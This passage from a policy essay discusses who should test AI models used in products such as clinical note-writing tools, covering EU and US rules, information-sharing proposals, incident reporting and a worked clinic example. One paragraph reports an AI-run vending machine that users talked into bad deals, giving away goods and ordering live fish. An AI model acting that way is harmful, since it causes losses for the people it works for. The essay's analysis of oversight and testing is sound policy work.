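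A developer whose model goes into a high-risk product must also agree in writing with the product's provider on the information, access and other help it will give. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that only suppliers with a direct contract concerning that product should owe this help, and that they should be free to rule out high-risk uses in their terms. Schnurr would deny this freedom to a supplier that already has such a contract and whose marketing or conduct shows that it knew of the use and accepted it.

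Both approaches would probably cover a developer that advertises to hospitals while its terms forbid clinical use. They do less for a clinic whose supplier forbids clinical use and doesn't advertise the model for it. If the clinic uses the model anyway, it may find that nobody further up the supply chain owes it anything.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The developer's documentation duties do, but the site's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*. Every site must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but it does not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

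Supervision is also split. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, but it generally oversees products built on them only if the model and the product come from the same corporate group. National authorities oversee most other products and the deployment sites. If a fault comes from the way one firm's product uses another firm's model, each supervisor may see only part of the evidence.

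### Rules written for catastrophes

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models. A developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, whose developers must always assess four dangers: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, developers have to evaluate models in ways that bring out their abilities, including when other software gives them tools. That is closer to real use than a set of exam questions. But these tests are meant to show how dangerous a model could be, and a model that passes them all can still leave a medicine out of a clinic's notes.

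California's SB 53 (2025) has a similar focus. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on large developers, and Illinois passed a similar law in 2026. None of the three laws would apply to a note-writing tool that dropped one medicine in every fifty notes at one clinic.

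The outside assessors that OpenAI and Anthropic admitted in autumn 2026 also examine the developers' own models and practices, not what customers do with them. One of them, METR, is a nonprofit evaluator with about 30 staff, and its risk evaluations deal almost entirely with what the most advanced models could do when acting on their own. It could not visit thousands of clinics, and it would make little sense to ask it to. Severe dangers that come with the model are the same for every customer, so testing for them centrally is efficient.

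### What other lawmakers have chosen

Schwab and colleagues reviewed the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, a group that includes the EU but not the United States or China. They found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI, of which 43 put a duty on the deployer, 40 on the provider and another 30 on a national authority.

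The near tie doesn't show that the work is evenly divided, because a line of guidance counts the same as a statute, and 13 of Australia's 25 provisions come from one state, New South Wales. Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. Two of those six place a duty on the firm that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea, although the paper's abstract says no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty.

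Self-assessment appears in 90 of the provisions, and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party (some allow either). Most provisions name a kind of test without saying what counts as passing it. A site in most of these countries therefore can't learn from the law whether it or its supplier should do the testing, or when a result is good enough.

### Whether the duty should follow control or knowledge

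Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, would divide responsibility among firms according to each one's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The organisation that uses the AI in a regulated activity would still carry the main responsibility. They reason that developers know a model's limitations but not how people will use it, while users know how they use it but may never learn of its limitations. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined, so no firm could have found them earlier.

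Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests a developer's own trial may reveal little about how a system will perform at another site. Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business in the company's offices. The first attempt lost money, and a second, with better models and more oversight, went much better. When the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. This is only one anecdote, and users at both sites could talk the system into bad deals. But Anthropic had tested the whole system in an office on the same task, and the result still didn't carry over to the Journal's office.

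Whoever controls a model seems the right party to repair its faults, but not necessarily to look for them. Suppose a new version of a model starts turning "no chest pain" into "chest pain" when a patient speaks quickly. Only the developer can change the model, but the clinic has the recordings and the developer doesn't. If control alone decided who had to test, the duty would fall on the developer, which can't see the problem.

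*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley. It recommends that an organisation take on a risk-management task if it has enough information or capability to act constructively, could develop that capability, or has substantially more of either than others in the chain.

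This works better for testing, partly because two firms can owe the same test at once. The developer and the downstream provider both know enough to check for invented symptoms, and duplicate checks are better than none. The weakness is that a firm can avoid the duty by never looking at its customers' notes, because it then has no information about them. The wording about developing a capability partly fixes this for a large company, which could hire people to look. It requires little more of a clinic with four clinicians, which is probably right.

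It would make sense to use both rules. Whoever has the information and ability to test would do so, and whoever has control would have to fix the problems the tests find.

### Published results and test kits

Developers could publish results for each type of use, such as drafting notes or answering questions about a chart, and supply a kit that lets customers repeat the tests. Schnurr lists what suppliers might share about accuracy: average performance, how much it varies between settings, what tends to trigger failures, and how the supplier ran its tests. Under this scheme, general facts would be public and marked with the version they describe, while more sensitive figures could go to customers under a confidentiality agreement. Singapore already offers something similar, a voluntary 2026 *Starter Kit* for testing applications built on large language models.

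A kit would be most useful for locating a fault. If the model answers 95% of the kit's cases correctly in the developer's own tests but only 80% inside the downstream provider's product, the problem probably lies in the product's instructions or in what it feeds the model. Without the developer's figure, the downstream provider would know only that one answer in five was wrong.

Once a kit's test cases are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have already seen the cases. An independent body could guard against this by keeping some cases private. The cases also come from outside the clinic, so a good result shows that the product is properly connected to the model but gives little evidence of how well it handles that clinic's accents, drug names and habits.

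### Warning before a model changes

Schnurr distinguishes information that a supplier sends unprompted from information that a customer requests. Notice of updates should be sent unprompted, because a customer cannot ask about a change it has not heard of. A developer therefore needs a working contact for every downstream provider, and each provider needs one for every site.

Besides notice, the downstream provider needs the old version to stay available while it compares the two versions. OpenAI's recent releases have come four to eight weeks apart, and a developer that kept every version for a year at that pace would be running many at once. That takes computing power, and an old version may have security flaws that the new one fixes. An overlap of about three months seems a fair compromise. It is long enough to rerun a fixed set of cases and do a short silent run, but much too short for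 audits like Stanford's.

Some buyers already require retesting. Schwab and colleagues report that Japan's 2026 guideline for government purchases of generative AI requires a check before release and another after a major model update. The guideline binds only firms that sell to the government. A large hospital group could write the same requirement into its own contracts, but a small clinic probably could not get it unless the downstream provider offered it to every customer.

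### Reports that travel back up

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a site that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system to immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The site must suspend use if it has reason to think the system is risky even when staff follow the instructions.

Schnurr points out that the Act's article on serious incidents creates no matching duty between the provider and its suppliers, so whether the model's developer helps to investigate depends on its agreement with the provider. The developer may be the only firm that can find the cause, because a provider that reaches a model over the internet typically has no access to the developer's logs.

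For note-writing tools, unreported small failures are a bigger gap. If a nurse notices a missing allergy in time, nobody has to report it because nothing serious has happened. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act, which found that neither requires reporting near misses or provides a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count. If 200 clinics each corrected one missing allergy in a month, each clinic would see only a single slip, even though the total would point to a fault in the product or the model.

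Schnurr would have suppliers pass on incidents they learn about from other systems using the same model, and suggests a shared industry database like those in aviation. Gardhouse and colleagues would pool information in the AI Office or another central body. The AI Office had about 125 staff for all its work in late 2025, so it would struggle to read thousands of reports about notes. The downstream provider is a better first collector, because it can compare reports from clinics that use the same product. But it has a commercial reason to play them down, which is an argument for also sending the totals to somebody outside the firm.

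### Less work for small sites

EU law eases some requirements for small firms, but the relief concerns those that build AI systems. Small and medium-sized providers may use a simplified form for their technical documents and scale their quality systems to their size. This is reasonable as long as it reduces paperwork and not testing, since a note written by a five-person start-up's system can harm a patient as easily as one written by a large company's.

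For small sites, the equivalent would be a short list of checks that only the site can do, with the downstream provider or a group of clinics doing the rest. The list has to state exactly what the site must check, because otherwise the site could end up checking nothing. Like a regional hub, the downstream provider should also break down the shared results, in this case by type of site and by language.

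Any division of the work risks what Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge are spread over so many firms that none has a complete view. Some suppliers are also easy to overlook. If the product looks up drug names on an outside website, the firm that runs that site is neither a developer nor a provider under the Act.

Schnurr proposes passing information along the chain of existing contracts, so that each firm deals only with its direct suppliers and customers. This is practical, but it works only as well as the least careful firm in the chain. Schnurr also wants regulators to say which requests a supplier may refuse, since answering every broad question would be costly. These proposals suit suppliers well, and the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared received support or input from companies including Microsoft and Apple.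 Microsoft also funded the research by Reed and colleagues.

A default rule would help more than a longer list of shared duties. When no contract assigns a test, the downstream provider should be responsible for it, since that provider has a contract with the site and usually with the developer or a cloud company that resells the model.

### A clinic, a note-writing product and a model

Suppose a clinic with four clinicians sees 80 patients a day and uses software that drafts a note from each recorded consultation. The firm that sells the software has 400 such clinics as customers. The software uses another company's language model, and that company has never heard of the clinic.

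| Test | Who does it | What the others supply |
|---|---|---|
| Medical vocabulary, languages and long transcripts | Developer | Downstream provider: examples of past failures |
| Omissions, inventions and remarks given to the wrong speaker, over hundreds of notes | Downstream provider | Developer: known failure modes. Clinics: recordings that patients have agreed to share |
| Known triggers, such as interpreters or a parent speaking for a child | Downstream provider, with staged consultations | Clinics: a list of the situations they meet |
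| A second look at a sample of those results | Group of clinics or a regional hub | Downstream provider: recordings, drafts and scoring rules |
| Whether each part of the note reaches the right place in the record | Clinic | Downstream provider: a test account and help with the set-up |
| Local accents, microphones and drug names | Clinic, on about 30 consultations | Downstream provider: a scoring sheet |
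| Whether clinicians correct the draft before signing it | Clinic | Downstream provider: the draft, kept beside the final note |

The clinic is still responsible to its patients for the notes. In the EU, the AI Act would require the developer to document its model for the downstream provider. But if the product is not high-risk, the Act gives the clinic little right to test results from anyone, so it has to secure them in its contract.

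Now suppose the developer releases a new version of the model.

1. The developer tells the downstream provider what has changed and which weaknesses it knows of, and keeps the old version running for three months.
2. The downstream provider runs 300 stored consultations through the new version. Its staff compare each note with the recording and with the old version's note.
3. If the results hold up, the new version drafts notes silently for some live consultations, while clinicians go on seeing the old version's drafts.
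4. The downstream provider sends the clinics a summary, including anything that got worse.
5. The clinic runs its own 30 consultations through the new version and checks that the notes still arrive in the right places.
6. The downstream provider switches a few clinics first, then the others, and can switch any of them back.
7. A clinic that finds a fault reports it to the downstream provider, which tries the same recording on both versions. If only the new one fails, the report goes to the developer, who should warn every other firm that builds on the model.

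For each update, the downstream provider reads for 25 hours and each of the 400 clinics reads for two and a half, about 1,025 hours in total. If every clinic read 300 notes itself, the total would be 10,000 hours.

The clinic's sample of 30 notes is too small to measure accuracy. If the update raises the share of notes with a missing medicine from 1% to 5%, the chance of finding at least one such note in the sample rises from about 26% to about 79%, so finding one is weak evidence that the update made the model worse. The downstream provider would expect about 15 such notes in its sample of 300, up from three, an increase it would be unlikely to overlook.

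The 30 consultations are meant to catch faults that affect many notes at this clinic and perhaps nowhere else. If the new version spoils one note in ten by writing doses in a form that the clinic's record software rejects, the clinic has about a 96% chance of seeing the fault at least once in those 30 consultations. The other 399 clinics may use different software and never see it.

Much of this depends on the developer keeping the old version available for the full three months. If the developer withdraws it early, the downstream provider has to choose between an untested model and no model, unless it has kept a second developer's model tested and ready. That costs money but is possible if the provider, like Penda, made the model easy to swap. Without a backup, the provider should switch the drafting off until the tests are done, and the clinicians would have to type their own notes for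 a week or two.
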